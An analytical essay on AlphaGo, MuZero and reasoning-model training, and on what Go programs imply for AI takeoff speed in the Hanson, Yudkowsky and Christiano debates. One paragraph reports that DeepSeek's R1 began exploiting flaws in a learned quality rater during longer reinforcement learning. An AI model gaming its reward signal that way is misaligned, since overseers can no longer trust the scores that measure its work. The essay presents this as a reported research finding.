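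Full information turned out to be the easiest requirement to drop. By early 2017, months before Mowshowitz asked about poker, two programs, DeepStack and Libratus, had beaten professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. They combined self-play with search, but accounted for all the hands each player might hold. In 2020 Noam Brown and colleagues brought this approach closer to AlphaZero with ReBeL, which treats the players' shared beliefs about the hidden cards like a board position. But all three programs still had the exact rules of poker and the result of each hand.

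### MuZero learns its own rules

DeepMind's MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues announced in November 2019, removed the need for exact rules during search. It has three learned parts. The first turns the program's input into a list of numbers. The second takes that list and a possible action, and predicts the next list and any reward. The third gives move probabilities and a value, like AlphaGo Zero's network. Tree search then runs on the predicted lists, whereas AlphaGo's search used real board positions.

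To train these parts, the team took a moment from a recorded game and had MuZero predict the rewards, values and move probabilities for the next five steps, given the actions that were actually played. They compared these predictions with the recorded rewards, the later results and the search's choices. MuZero didn't have to predict what the board or screen would look like, only what matters for choosing a move.

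MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and the Japanese game shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record for average scores on the 57 Atari games. In Go, errors in its learned model did not build up much as the search went deeper. MuZero trained with about a tenth of a second of search per move, but with ten seconds it still played as well as a search using the true rules. More search helped less on Atari, where the network played well even with no real look-ahead. This suggests that it had gained most of the benefit of search during training, as AlphaGo Zero's network had.

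MuZero planned its moves without an exact simulator, which refutes the claim that a program must be given the rules in order to plan. But it still trained on millions of games played in exact simulators, which provided the legal moves at each turn, carried out the move it chose, and scored the result.

Robots give better evidence about training without a perfect simulator. In 2022 Philipp Wu and colleagues had a four-legged robot learn entirely in the real world, using a learned model to practise in imagination. It started on its back and was walking after about an hour. EfficientZero, which needed two hours per Atari game, provides similar evidence. Walking is still an easy case for the simulator argument, because sensors can measure at once whether the robot is upright and moving forwards, whereas a negotiator has no comparable way to tell during the talks whether an offer was wise.

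### Can the verdict come from a machine?

The need for a clear test of success has lasted longest, and language models have made it more important. A computer can check an arithmetic answer against the known one, run a program on test cases, or verify a formal proof, as with AlphaProof. Developers can therefore train a model on such problems by rewarding each success, much as DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero on the results of finished games.

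In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a clear demonstration. It trained a model called R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers, rewarding only correct results and a required layout. The model's score on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The researchers also tried Monte Carlo tree search, citing AlphaGo as their inspiration, and gave up. A text can continue in vastly more ways than a game, and they could not train a value network good enough to guide the search. So they kept AlphaGo's automatic verdict and dropped its tree, which is awkward for anyone who thought that search was the essential ingredient. (The model did learn to reconsider its steps and try other approaches within its written reasoning, which does some of the same work.)

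It is less clear whether such gains spread to tasks without an answer key. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than twenty publicly available reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics improved little at other tasks. The training method made a large difference. When they trained one model on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning also improved it somewhat in other subjects, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse in them. But the tests in those subjects mostly had known answers too, so the results show gains spreading only between tasks that have an answer key.

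For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek's finished model R1 relied on examples prepared by people and on another model's ratings of quality. DeepSeek limited the reinforcement learning that used these ratings to a few hundred steps because, with longer training, R1 began to exploit flaws in them, the same problem as with the substitute music critic of 2016.

Two other projects from 2025 went further. Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI replaced the answer key with a checklist for each question, which a second model marked item by item. On medical questions, models trained this way did up to about 30% better than models trained with a single overall mark. But the test also used checklists, so part of the gain may come from learning to score well on checklists.

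In November 2025 DeepSeek trained one model to grade mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, starting from proofs that experts had marked, and a second model to write proofs that the first would accept. As the proofs improved, they gave the grader harder material to learn from, in a loop much like AlphaGo Zero's. The resulting system solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. No exact rule decides whether such a proof is good, but mathematicians nearly always agree once they have read it carefully, and the grader learned to predict their shared judgment. The method has less to learn from where experts disagree, or where they find out only years later who was right.

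## Was AlphaGo a leap, or what more hardware and effort should have bought?

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in October 2015 was rated about 1,200 Elo points above Crazy Stone, the best earlier program in DeepMind's tests. Under the Elo formula, that lead means winning about 999 games in a thousand. To people who expected a local takeoff, this looked like a small example of what they feared, with one laboratory suddenly far ahead of everyone else.

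Brundage objected in March 2016 that AlphaGo and Crazy Stone were not really comparable, because AlphaGo came from a large team with enormous computing power and Crazy Stone from a much smaller project. He proposed tracking several "states of the art", one for each level of resources, and comparing programs only within a level. He expected AlphaGo's lead to shrink, though not to vanish, after adjusting for hardware, data and effort.

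### Adjusting for hardware, data and effort

For its 2016 paper, DeepMind ran the same version of AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, with two seconds per move. In the table, CPUs are ordinary processors and GPUs are graphics processors, which run neural networks much faster.

| Version | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single machine | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| Single machine | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
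| Single machine | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| Single machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Distributed | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| Distributed | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| Distributed (played Fan Hui) | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| Distributed | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The networks and the search method were the same in every row, so hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. Crazy Stone used no GPUs and slightly fewer CPUs than the smallest version in the table. Brundage found no earlier Go program with more than about 36 CPUs. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* also lists differences in hardware as a weakness in its data, because the programs ran on anything from two-core laptops to AlphaGo's cluster.

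When DeepMind compared AlphaGo with other programs on a single machine, it used the version with eight GPUs, which was 961 Elo points ahead of Crazy Stone. Brundage wrote that with one GPU, AlphaGo would have been only slightly ahead of Crazy Stone and Zen. The one-GPU version's lead over Crazy Stone was 252 points, about a quarter of the lead DeepMind reported. "Slightly" is still an understatement, since a 252-point lead means winning about four games in five.

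Other programs were also improving quickly. Amateur dan ranks in Go run up to about 7 dan, and professionals have a separate scale above them. Facebook's darkfmcts3, the work of one or two people, had reached a solid 5 dan, up two or three ranks in a few months. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks. Both projects were using deep learning before DeepMind announced its result, so AlphaGo's lead over the newest programs was smaller than its lead over the ones in the paper.

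Brundage had less evidence for the other two adjustments, for data and effort. He did not know what data AlphaGo's rivals had learned from. DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people on the project, including David Silver and Aja Huang, who both knew computer Go well. He would have been more impressed if the company had simply applied DQN to Go and got the same result. The best support for his point about effort predates the match. Alex Champandard, who worked on AI for games, recalled that experts at a gathering about a year earlier generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go.

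In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years. Brundage takes the Lee Sedol match as the test and counts the forecast as one year off. He adds that progress slowed after 2011, so Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated the exercise in early 2015. The forecast is some evidence that AlphaGo arrived roughly on trend, but its accuracy was partly luck.

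### What the hardware figures leave out

More than half of the gain in DeepMind's table came from adding a second GPU. That step added 557 Elo points, while going from 2 GPUs to 280 added only 430. A single GPU probably could not evaluate positions fast enough to keep 48 CPUs busy, which makes the one-GPU version a poor guide to how good the method was.

A faster computer also helps only if the program can use it. Without its neural networks, AlphaGo's tree search was much weaker than Crazy Stone, and GPUs were no use to a program that had no networks to run on them. Much of AlphaGo's apparent hardware advantage therefore came from having software that could use the hardware. Brundage saw that the fair test would be to run Crazy Stone or the new Zen on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's, or AlphaGo and darkfmcts3 on the same machine.

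Even that test would leave out training. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's networks on 50 GPUs for about a month, and the one-GPU version benefited from that training, which the table doesn't include. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a LessWrong post, addresses the same problem in its proposal to run new chess programs on old hardware. Some of a modern program's opening and endgame knowledge came from large computers, so the post suggests removing that knowledge or at least measuring how much it helps.

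AlphaGo's lead still needs adjusting for hardware, but these objections make it impossible to say exactly how much of it came from hardware and how much from ideas. Brundage concluded only that there was probably some gain on equal hardware, and that nobody knew how much.

### Extending the curve to Lee Sedol

Brundage then made a prediction for the Lee Sedol match by plotting AlphaGo's rating against the number of GPUs and extending the line. He treated longer thinking time as equivalent to more hardware. DeepMind's test had allowed two seconds per move, and he assumed the match would allow about five minutes.

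The table gives enough information to repeat the sum approximately. Between 8 and 280 GPUs, the hardware doubled about 5.1 times and the rating rose by 278 points, or 54 per doubling. Five minutes is 150 times as long as two seconds, so

$$3{,}168 + 54 \times \log_2 150 \approx 3{,}560$$

Brundage's graph reached about 3,500, roughly Lee's level. He warned that returns to hardware might fall at higher levels of skill, but said that a naive model is often better than no model. He also expected DeepMind to have improved the program itself.

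AlphaGo's win over Lee did not confirm the hardware curve, because DeepMind had changed the program since it beat Fan Hui. The new version had larger networks, which were trained for longer and ran on Google's specialised chips. With equal thinking time, it was rated about 600 points above the old one, and that improvement came from both hardware and software.

### Constantin's survey

In January 2017 Constantin asked a broader question: in which fields had deep learning produced a jump above the earlier trend?

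| Field | Was there a jump? | Her evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Yes | Errors fell sharply in 2012, when a deep network won the annual ImageNet contest |
| Speech recognition | Yes | Accuracy had been levelling off until deep networks arrived in 2011 |
| Strategy games | None that she could establish | Chess ratings rose steadily, and AlphaGo used far more hardware and data than its rivals |
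| Atari games | Unclear | There was no earlier trend to compare with |
| Translation | Unclear | People much preferred Google's new neural system, but the standard automatic score had barely moved |
| Other language tasks | No | Progress in question answering and paraphrase detection stayed on trend |

Her doubts had independent support from chess. The one clear jump in chess program ratings, in 2008, came from a program with no deep learning, and she attributed the jump to hardware. Giraffe, a deep-learning chess program from 2015, was only about as strong as the best programs of the late 1990s. For Go, she relied on Brundage's essay and his hardware graph, so her agreement with him there is not separate evidence.

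Her survey also deals with a trap in reading Elo charts. A steady rise in Elo looks undramatic, but the scale is logarithmic. Rearranging the Elo formula gives the odds that player A beats player B:

$$\text{odds} = 10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}$$

A program that gains 100 Elo points a year has odds of about 1.8 to 1 of beating its original version after one year, 3.2 to 1 after two, and 10 to 1 after four. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds. Since computing power was also growing exponentially, Constantin concluded that game programs got roughly linear returns from it.

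The returns appear lower in DeepMind's own figures. Each doubling of hardware would have to add 120 Elo points to double the odds of winning. At 54 points, each doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.4, so they grow slightly more slowly than the square root of the hardware. Constantin acknowledged elsewhere in the survey that the Go curve might be worse than linear even in Elo, and that doing better would take new algorithms.

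She later corrected her conclusion that progress in image recognition was slowing. She had based it on accuracy, which rose by less each year, but accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the gains have to shrink as a program approaches it. A program that halves its error rate from 20% to 10%, and then again to 5%, gains ten points of accuracy the first time and only five the second. When she used the logarithm of the error rate, progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly a straight line with a jump in 2012. The correction weakens her case for scepticism, since she had taken the slowdown as a sign that deep learning might be near its limits.

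### If hardware buys skill

A sceptic who attributes AlphaGo's strength to its hardware has to accept that more hardware would make it stronger. Brundage accepted this. He wrote that "human-level" is "not a magical stopping point", and thought that enough expert effort could also solve hard problems.

He also suggested that if DeepMind had waited 10 or 20 years to try these algorithms, better hardware might have taken them from amateur to superhuman play in one jump. Ten or 20 years earlier, they probably could not have reached superhuman play at all. The size of a jump therefore depends partly on how much computing power is available when somebody finds a method that can use it. This complicates the hardware argument against the takeoff claim, because a method for general AI might also be found late.

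Evidence from the next two years was mixed. AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points above the version that beat Lee, despite playing on far fewer chips, so the hardware used during play cannot explain that gain. But OpenAI estimated in 2018 that training AlphaGo Zero had taken about 300,000 times as much computation as training the network that won ImageNet in 2012.

The hardware needed then fell quickly. Facebook trained its copy of AlphaGo Zero's approach on thousands of GPUs for two weeks. In 2019 David Wu, the developer of KataGo, reported that his program had surpassed Facebook's after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. The first superhuman Go program required the budget of a very large company, but within a few years a small project could do better by building on published methods.

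### Christiano and Yudkowsky on Go

The argument about AlphaGo resumed in September 2021, when Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, debated AI takeoff with Yudkowsky in a series of online chats. Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful and to transform the economy over years rather than days. In his summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander describes Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side, but says he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

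Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo should have surprised anyone who believed in smooth progress. Christiano replied that there had been very little investment in Go before DeepMind arrived, and that one should expect a jump of a few years' progress when a large laboratory enters a field whose leading program is the work of one programmer. He did not expect the same with general AI, because companies would by then be spending enormous sums on it and would already have found the easy improvements.

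This extends Brundage's adjustment for effort into a theory of when jumps occur. Christiano also tried to measure AlphaGo's jump in handicap stones, the extra stones that a weaker player receives. He estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, but he attributed one of those stones to extra computing power during play, which left the improvement roughly in line with that rate.

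AlphaGo Zero was harder to fit in. Christiano at first put it five or six years ahead of the trend. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked stones in hindsight because they made the past look smooth, and said that Elo was the obvious measure. Christiano answered that the graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, but he redid the sum in Elo. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and he took the earlier rate of progress to be about 200 points a year:

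$$\frac{3{,}200}{200} - 5 = 11 \text{ years ahead of trend}$$

Some of this came from better hardware, and ratings based on games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate the gaps. After allowing for everything, Christiano's best guess was ten years, which he admitted was "a lot bigger than 5". That was a real concession to Yudkowsky, although Christiano still thought that low investment explained it.

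The same rate gives a rough idea of how much the answer depends on the version of AlphaGo. The next table lists each version's lead over Crazy Stone.

| Version | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo on one GPU | 252 | 1.3 |
| AlphaGo on eight GPUs | 961 | 4.8 |
| AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, 2015 | 1,211 | 6.1 |
| AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, 2016 | 1,810 | 9.1 |
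| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 3,256 | 16.3 |

Brundage's essay covers the first three rows, while Yudkowsky's case rests mainly on the last. A reader could accept that the Fan Hui version was unremarkable given its resources and still think the progress in the two years after it was extraordinary.

Yudkowsky objected more broadly that smooth progress in the ingredients does not guarantee smooth progress in the results. AlphaGo contained few new ideas compared with the existing technology it used, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. He argued that a prototype of general AI might similarly combine familiar parts and suddenly work, without an earlier version that did nearly as well and earned a fortune. Christiano thought such jumps were rare for important technologies. He also complained that Yudkowsky kept treating AlphaGo as a successful prediction without saying what his view ruled out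 in the near future.

The two men disagreed less about Go than about whether general AI would resemble it. Low investment does explain much of AlphaGo's lead, but the same explanation can be made to fit any surprise by defining the field afterwards so narrowly that few people were working in it. Christiano's version is testable only if he says beforehand which fields are crowded. A prediction about general AI also has to allow for the possibility that most of the money is going into a method that turns out not to be the important one.

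### How large a jump is unusual?

AI Impacts looked for an answer in the history of technology. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), Grace and her colleagues measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate, as Christiano did for Go. If a figure has been rising by 2 units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years' progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. They counted jumps of more than 10 years as moderate and those of 100 years or more as large.

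They examined 38 trends and found a jump of at least moderate size in 20 of them. Ten events caused a large jump that was also a clear break from the earlier trend. The first nuclear weapons, for instance, were worth about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit of weight. But the team chose trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures overstate how common jumps are.

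By this standard, Christiano's final estimate puts AlphaGo Zero on the borderline of a moderate jump, far smaller than the one nuclear weapons made. Such a jump would still be unusual for AI. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018, and puts the 2008 jump at four years. The 2012 ImageNet winner did not qualify either, although Constantin had called it a clear break. Both findings can be right, because a result can stand out on a graph without being ten years early. There were also only two earlier years of ImageNet results for calculating a trend.

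Go is not among the finished case studies, although AI Impacts had called it "particularly important" to check, with an adjustment for hardware. Nuño Sempere quotes the list of research ideas where it said this in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. The project's general conclusion favours the sceptics. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts was not convinced by any argument that AI is more likely than other technologies to make a large jump, but it left the question open.

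### Thirty years or a few months?

Brundage suspected that human players span a fairly small part of the range of possible skill. If so, a steadily improving program could pass from the level of the worst players to that of the best before people had time to react. Alexander explains in *where the falling einstein meets the rising mouse* that he had found a similar argument convincing until he saw Grace's data on chess and Go. Chess programs took about fifty years to get from the worst human players to the best. Go programs had also improved fairly gradually before the "pretty big leap" of AlphaGo.

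Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first Go program to 1968 and says the best programs could probably beat human beginners by 1987, though the early evidence is thin. She dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, so progress from beginner to superhuman level took more than 30 years. By her date, Yamashita's forecast was off by two years instead of one.

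AlphaGo crossed the top of the range much faster. It beat Fan Hui, a professional but not one of the world's best, and then Lee Sedol five months later. Brundage's small band reasonably describes that last stretch, where a few hundred Elo points separate a professional from a champion, but not the whole distance from beginner to champion. However, most of Grace's 30 years come from a time when a few programmers worked on Go with little money, so they are a poor guide to how long a well-funded effort would need to cross the same range in another field.

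## Can a program that masters Go tell us anything about general intelligence?

DeepMind's lead was only in Go, whether it came from spending or from discovery. What that lead implies for general AI depends on what general intelligence consists of, and Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about that for years before AlphaGo first played a professional.

### Architecture and content

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They distinguished a mind's architecture, its general design for learning and reasoning, from its content, the knowledge and skills it has accumulated. Yudkowsky thought architecture mattered far more. In 2011 he estimated that about ten insights were still missing, and he expected an AI with the right design to quickly learn or rediscover whatever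 else it needed. Hanson thought a capable mind was mostly content, and that no single project could gather enough of it to outpace everyone else.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep improving them in private until it can undercut most of the world's industries at once. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools, and then to use those tools to build even better ones. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically more productive than others, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a successful tool needs "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few key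 ones.

Yudkowsky's main example was humans and chimpanzees. The two species are closely related, yet only humans do science, so he inferred that a small improvement in brain architecture had made an enormous difference. He compared this to dialling a telephone number, where getting 90% of the digits right still fails to reach the person.

Hanson and Yudkowsky partly misunderstood each other about how fast an AI's capability would grow. Hanson took Yudkowsky to be predicting growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that he expected some years of work before the critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude by the time nanotechnology was invented. A rise lasting two years would serve his argument just as well. Their real disagreement was over whether one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

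Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011, before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson answered each of the six reasons Yudkowsky had given for thinking that powerful insights into architecture had yet to be found.

| Yudkowsky's evidence | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others | Brain chemistry, or clever people marrying each other, could explain this without any special design |
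| People make many predictable errors of reasoning | Every mind trades accuracy for speed and cost |
| Humans completely outcompeted chimpanzees | Language let humans accumulate culture |
| Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists | Many people could not either, and nobody has reason to think their brains have a different design |
| The invention of science sped up progress in many fields | Science needed enough people in contact with each other, not a new kind of brain |
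| Researchers who aim at general AI concentrate on architecture | They are a small group, and most AI researchers collect small insights |

He added two reasons of his own. Research on innovation finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and he thought most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power.

Hanson's replies offer other explanations for Yudkowsky's evidence without ruling Yudkowsky's out. His explanation of the chimpanzee evidence later persuaded Peter McCluskey, a commenter on Yudkowsky's 2017 post, who cited Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. By McCluskey's summary, three-year-old children do slightly worse than chimpanzees of the same age on most parts of IQ-like tests, and beat them only at learning from others. He asked why the effects of a much better general-purpose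 brain would be so hard to see at age three, if humans had one. A possible answer is that human brains mature slowly. Human adults beat chimpanzees on many of the tests, though not all.

### One company jumps ahead

On 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that it was a sign that time might be short, which Deep Blue's win at chess had not been. Chess-style search works badly in Go, and people play the game largely by intuition. If neural networks could do something similar, he argued, and a single design could also learn many Atari games, then human intelligence might be less complicated than people thought, and existing methods might already have reached some of its foundations.

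A commenter in the LessWrong thread *[Link] AlphaGo* replied that this argument "proves too much". When programs beat professionals at checkers and chess, searching through huge numbers of combinations looked like the foundation of intelligence, and Go players use the same kind of brain as chess players. Someone could have made the argument again when tree search brought Go programs up to a strong amateur level. Both inferences would have been wrong. Yudkowsky could answer that related networks had worked on images, Atari and Go, while chess search had mostly stayed in board games. That difference is real, but it depends on the range of tasks the method can handle, and the win over Fan Hui added only one more.

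By March, Yudkowsky was citing AlphaGo as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. He wrote that everything about it matched the "local" model, in which one company with a big insight jumps far ahead of the others. Hanson had expected AI companies to trade components. When Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that none of them did, Hanson replied that this would change as the technology improved. The technology had since improved, but as far as Yudkowsky knew, DeepMind had needed nothing from the firms that sold Go programs. It had kept the idea of Monte Carlo tree search and redone most of the rest.

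Yudkowsky was struck by the speed of the program's progress. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yudkowsky joked that it had taken only five months to go from landing one person on Mars to overpopulating it.

His description of AlphaGo is about half right. DeepMind did work alone, but AlphaGo inherited a fair amount of content through its tree search, its hand-made features and its developers' expertise in computer Go.

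Hanson answered that AlphaGo was a poor comparison for general AI because it was a single product, and sudden gains are normal in products. A firm can make such a gain with a small, secretive team, and its rivals may take a while to catch up. A nation's economy contains so many products that a big improvement in one barely changes the total, and a nation that stopped sharing ideas with others would do itself a lot of harm. General AI would have to handle nearly every mental task that matters to an economy, so Hanson expected it to develop as nations do, with many teams contributing and none very far in front.

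A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an economy consists of 1,000 equally important tasks, and somebody becomes ten times as good at one of them. The average level of skill rises from 1 to

$$\frac{999 \times 1 + 1 \times 10}{1{,}000} = 1.009$$

which is an increase of 0.9%. But this depends on the improvement staying within one task. If a single discovery makes a program ten times as good at 500 of the tasks, the average rises to 5.5.

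Hanson wrote that anyone who expected a local takeoff had to believe that small teams could make discoveries in AI that were much broader and larger than usual software innovations. He did not see the evidence for that, but said he would be persuaded by a dataset of software projects in which some group of AI programs clearly departed from the normal pattern of value, breadth and team size.

One of Hanson's readers offered a single example, a program that had recently beaten the best human players of another board game, Arimaa. According to a paper, the program had gained about 400 Elo points over the previous year. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added between 25 and 35 each, and many small ones made up the rest. Two changes therefore produced about 40% of the improvement, which is uneven but not inconsistent with what Hanson described.

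Other readers attacked the comparison with nations. One objection was that a single ambitious team could combine all the narrow solutions that everyone else had published. It could, but so could other teams, and anyone making this objection would have to explain why the first team would be so far ahead. A better objection was that power does not always follow economic output. An agent might be able to defeat an army without being able to manufacture anything, and it would then be dangerous without the breadth of a whole economy.

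### Centuries of Go knowledge, discarded

AlphaGo Zero gave Yudkowsky a much better example because it used no human games or hand-made features. In October 2017 he named two things that, on Hanson's view, should prevent rapid gains. One was a field's accumulated knowledge, but Zero played better without any of the opening patterns and tactics that people had worked out over centuries. The other was the need for components from many companies, but Zero was simpler than its predecessor. If nobody else could build one, he thought, it was because Google had special chips or DeepMind was unusually good at using ideas that anyone could read about.

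In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky relied mostly on self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself. Go programs later went from posing no threat to professionals to far surpassing all of them in two years, without this kind of self-improvement. So fast gains did not even require the mechanism he had spent most of the debate defending.

He then argued from Go to general AI. A general AI would have whatever makes people so adaptable, which AlphaGo lacked. If progress would be slow, specialised and dependent on a market of suppliers even for an AI with this ingredient, he reasoned, it should be at least as slow and specialised for a program without it, but progress in Go had not followed that pattern.

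This last step is the weakest. It assumes that narrow programs should be at least as hard to build as broad ones, while Hanson's view implies that they should be easier. Hanson replied that computer scientists have long had simple tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists far better than anyone can, and linear regression, which uses the simpler tool of matrix inversion, makes better predictions than people do. These tools together had come nowhere near general AI, and AlphaGo Zero added one more to the collection.

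Hanson added that most software solves problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and that programmers spend their effort managing the complications. He suggested that Yudkowsky's side might believe that enough good tools would make the complications unnecessary, so whoever found the last tool could race ahead. Hanson disagreed, but granted that neither view was easy to refute.

A reader pointed out that AlphaGo Zero did not fit the usual account of software. Earlier game programs had used a complicated mixture of parts to capture the structure of a game. DeepMind removed most of those parts and the program improved, so at least in Go, one powerful tool had replaced a combination of tools.

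Another exchange concerned what makes human intelligence general. One commenter observed that humans never evolved separate brain modules for physics, chemistry and programming. These abilities came along with others that evolution did select for, so an AI might also acquire them all at once. A second commenter compared the mind to a carpenter's toolbox, which is general because its saw, drill and screwdriver are each useful for many jobs and together cover most of the work. None of them is made just for building wardrobes or chests of drawers. Hanson could accept the first commenter's facts about evolution and still be right, if the mind has a great many such tools.

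The question was hard to settle partly because nobody had agreed on how to measure complexity. One commenter put the human genome at about 770 megabytes, of which 98.8% is the same in chimpanzees. The remaining 1.2% is about 9 megabytes, so whatever makes the human brain special has a rather short description. But the genome does not contain what a person learns after birth. Similarly, an AlphaGo network has the same architecture before and after it plays millions of games, but millions of its parameters change. A mind could have a simple design, as Yudkowsky thought, and still owe most of its ability to a vast amount of content, as Hanson thought.

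It then matters how easily a learner can acquire knowledge. AlphaGo Zero showed how quickly a simple design can do this when self-play supplies all the knowledge it needs. This is weak evidence about subjects such as medicine, where self-play cannot do so.

### Is one more tool any evidence?

Hanson's critics in 2017 complained that he was treating AlphaGo Zero as almost no evidence. He answered with a comparison to terrorism. A big attack is some reason to think that big attacks have become more frequent, but each day without one is a small reason to think they have become rarer, so a person who counts only the attacks will end up far too alarmed. He thought the whole recent record might well leave the estimate where it started.

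A simple model of random events makes his point exact. Suppose one view expects *a* big jumps per year on average and a rival view expects *b*. If *k* jumps occur in *T* years, the likelihood ratio in favour of the first view is

$$\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{k} e^{-(a-b)T}$$

The first factor grows with every jump, and the second shrinks with every year. The next table covers a ten-year period, with a big jump expected every 5 years under the first view and every 20 under the second. Both rates are invented.

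| Big jumps in ten years | Likelihood ratio in favour of frequent jumps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 14 |

Hanson is right that the evidence nearly cancels out if the decade had only one jump, but if it had two, the evidence clearly favours Yudkowsky. Hanson accepted in 2018 that two big jumps in a row would be stronger evidence.

The answer therefore depends on how many separate successes one counts. One commenter took AlphaGo Zero as the third or fourth success for the same kind of technique, after image recognition and Atari. Someone else could treat them all as one event, in which computers became fast enough to make neural networks useful and results followed in several fields within a few years. In that case, the table's row for one jump applies.

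The terrorism comparison also answers only part of Yudkowsky's argument, because it deals with how often big gains happen, and Zero was surprising for its simplicity as well. Hanson's account allows a simple tool to win at a narrow task, but it gives less reason to expect that removing human knowledge would make a program stronger. Zero was therefore some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, though weak. Even several jumps of its size would add little to the case for local takeoff, which requires a gain far larger and broader than any at Go.

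### What would change Hanson's mind?

Yudkowsky was frustrated that Hanson could so easily fit AlphaGo Zero into his existing view. On Sam Harris's podcast in 2018, Yudkowsky asked whether anything could change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". If a theory predicts that today's programs will be narrow and that things will be different once programs are general, nobody can show that it is wrong until general AI arrives.

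The complaint fits Hanson's 2017 reply, which mostly explains why AlphaGo Zero does not count, but it is less fair to his work overall, since he kept proposing tests. In 2018, after the software dataset of 2016, he suggested looking at how often researchers cite each other's papers. If progress in machine learning came in unusually large lumps, a few of the field's papers should receive an unusually large share of its citations. He expected no such pattern, because citations are distributed in much the same way in most fields once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year.

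The uniformity of citation patterns makes them a poor test of whether progress comes in large jumps. Hanson added a note conceding that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field, so that the best paper of the year would collect about the same share whether it was a slight improvement or a revolution. He thought this unlikely and wanted to see evidence for it. One of his readers raised a different problem, using the example of the atomic bomb. Many small advances led to the bomb, but the largest possible nuclear explosion stayed at zero until together they raised it to some 22 kilotons. Yudkowsky later used much the same argument against Christiano.

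In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson gave further examples of evidence he would take notice of: important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates, and cases where one big innovation had transformed the performance of a whole system. He did not think AlphaGo qualified. He was "happy to admit" that it was a lump, and that it did not fit a picture of every team making constant, equal progress. But he thought it matched the lumpiness of computer innovation over the previous 70 years. It is hard to know what that claim rules out without a figure for how large a lump would have broken the pattern.

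He also said that experienced AI researchers were less impressed by such demonstrations because they could list the simplifying assumptions behind them. People in the 1960s had thought that a program that could play chess would be able to do anything.

The most useful proposal came from a commenter on the 2017 reply who leaned towards Hanson. This person would move strongly towards Yudkowsky if scientists agreed that the human brain is simple and uniform, or if long-run data showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. The second test matches Hanson's statement that the best evidence is the complexity of the strongest, broadest existing systems. If AI became steadily broader while its design stayed simple, Hanson would be wrong, and people would find out before any catastrophe.

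Another commenter said that if researchers worked hard on networks that redesign themselves and saw no large improvement, that would be evidence against a runaway AI.

### General methods and general systems

In March 2016, Brundage wrote that deep reinforcement learning had so far produced "general approaches for building narrow systems". He accepted that the methods were fairly general, since researchers had used them on robots and dialogue as well as games. But he argued that progress on these methods did not imply much progress on general approaches for building general systems. That would require transfer learning, in which a program uses what it learned on one task to do another, and transfer learning had not yet had a breakthrough comparable to AlphaGo.

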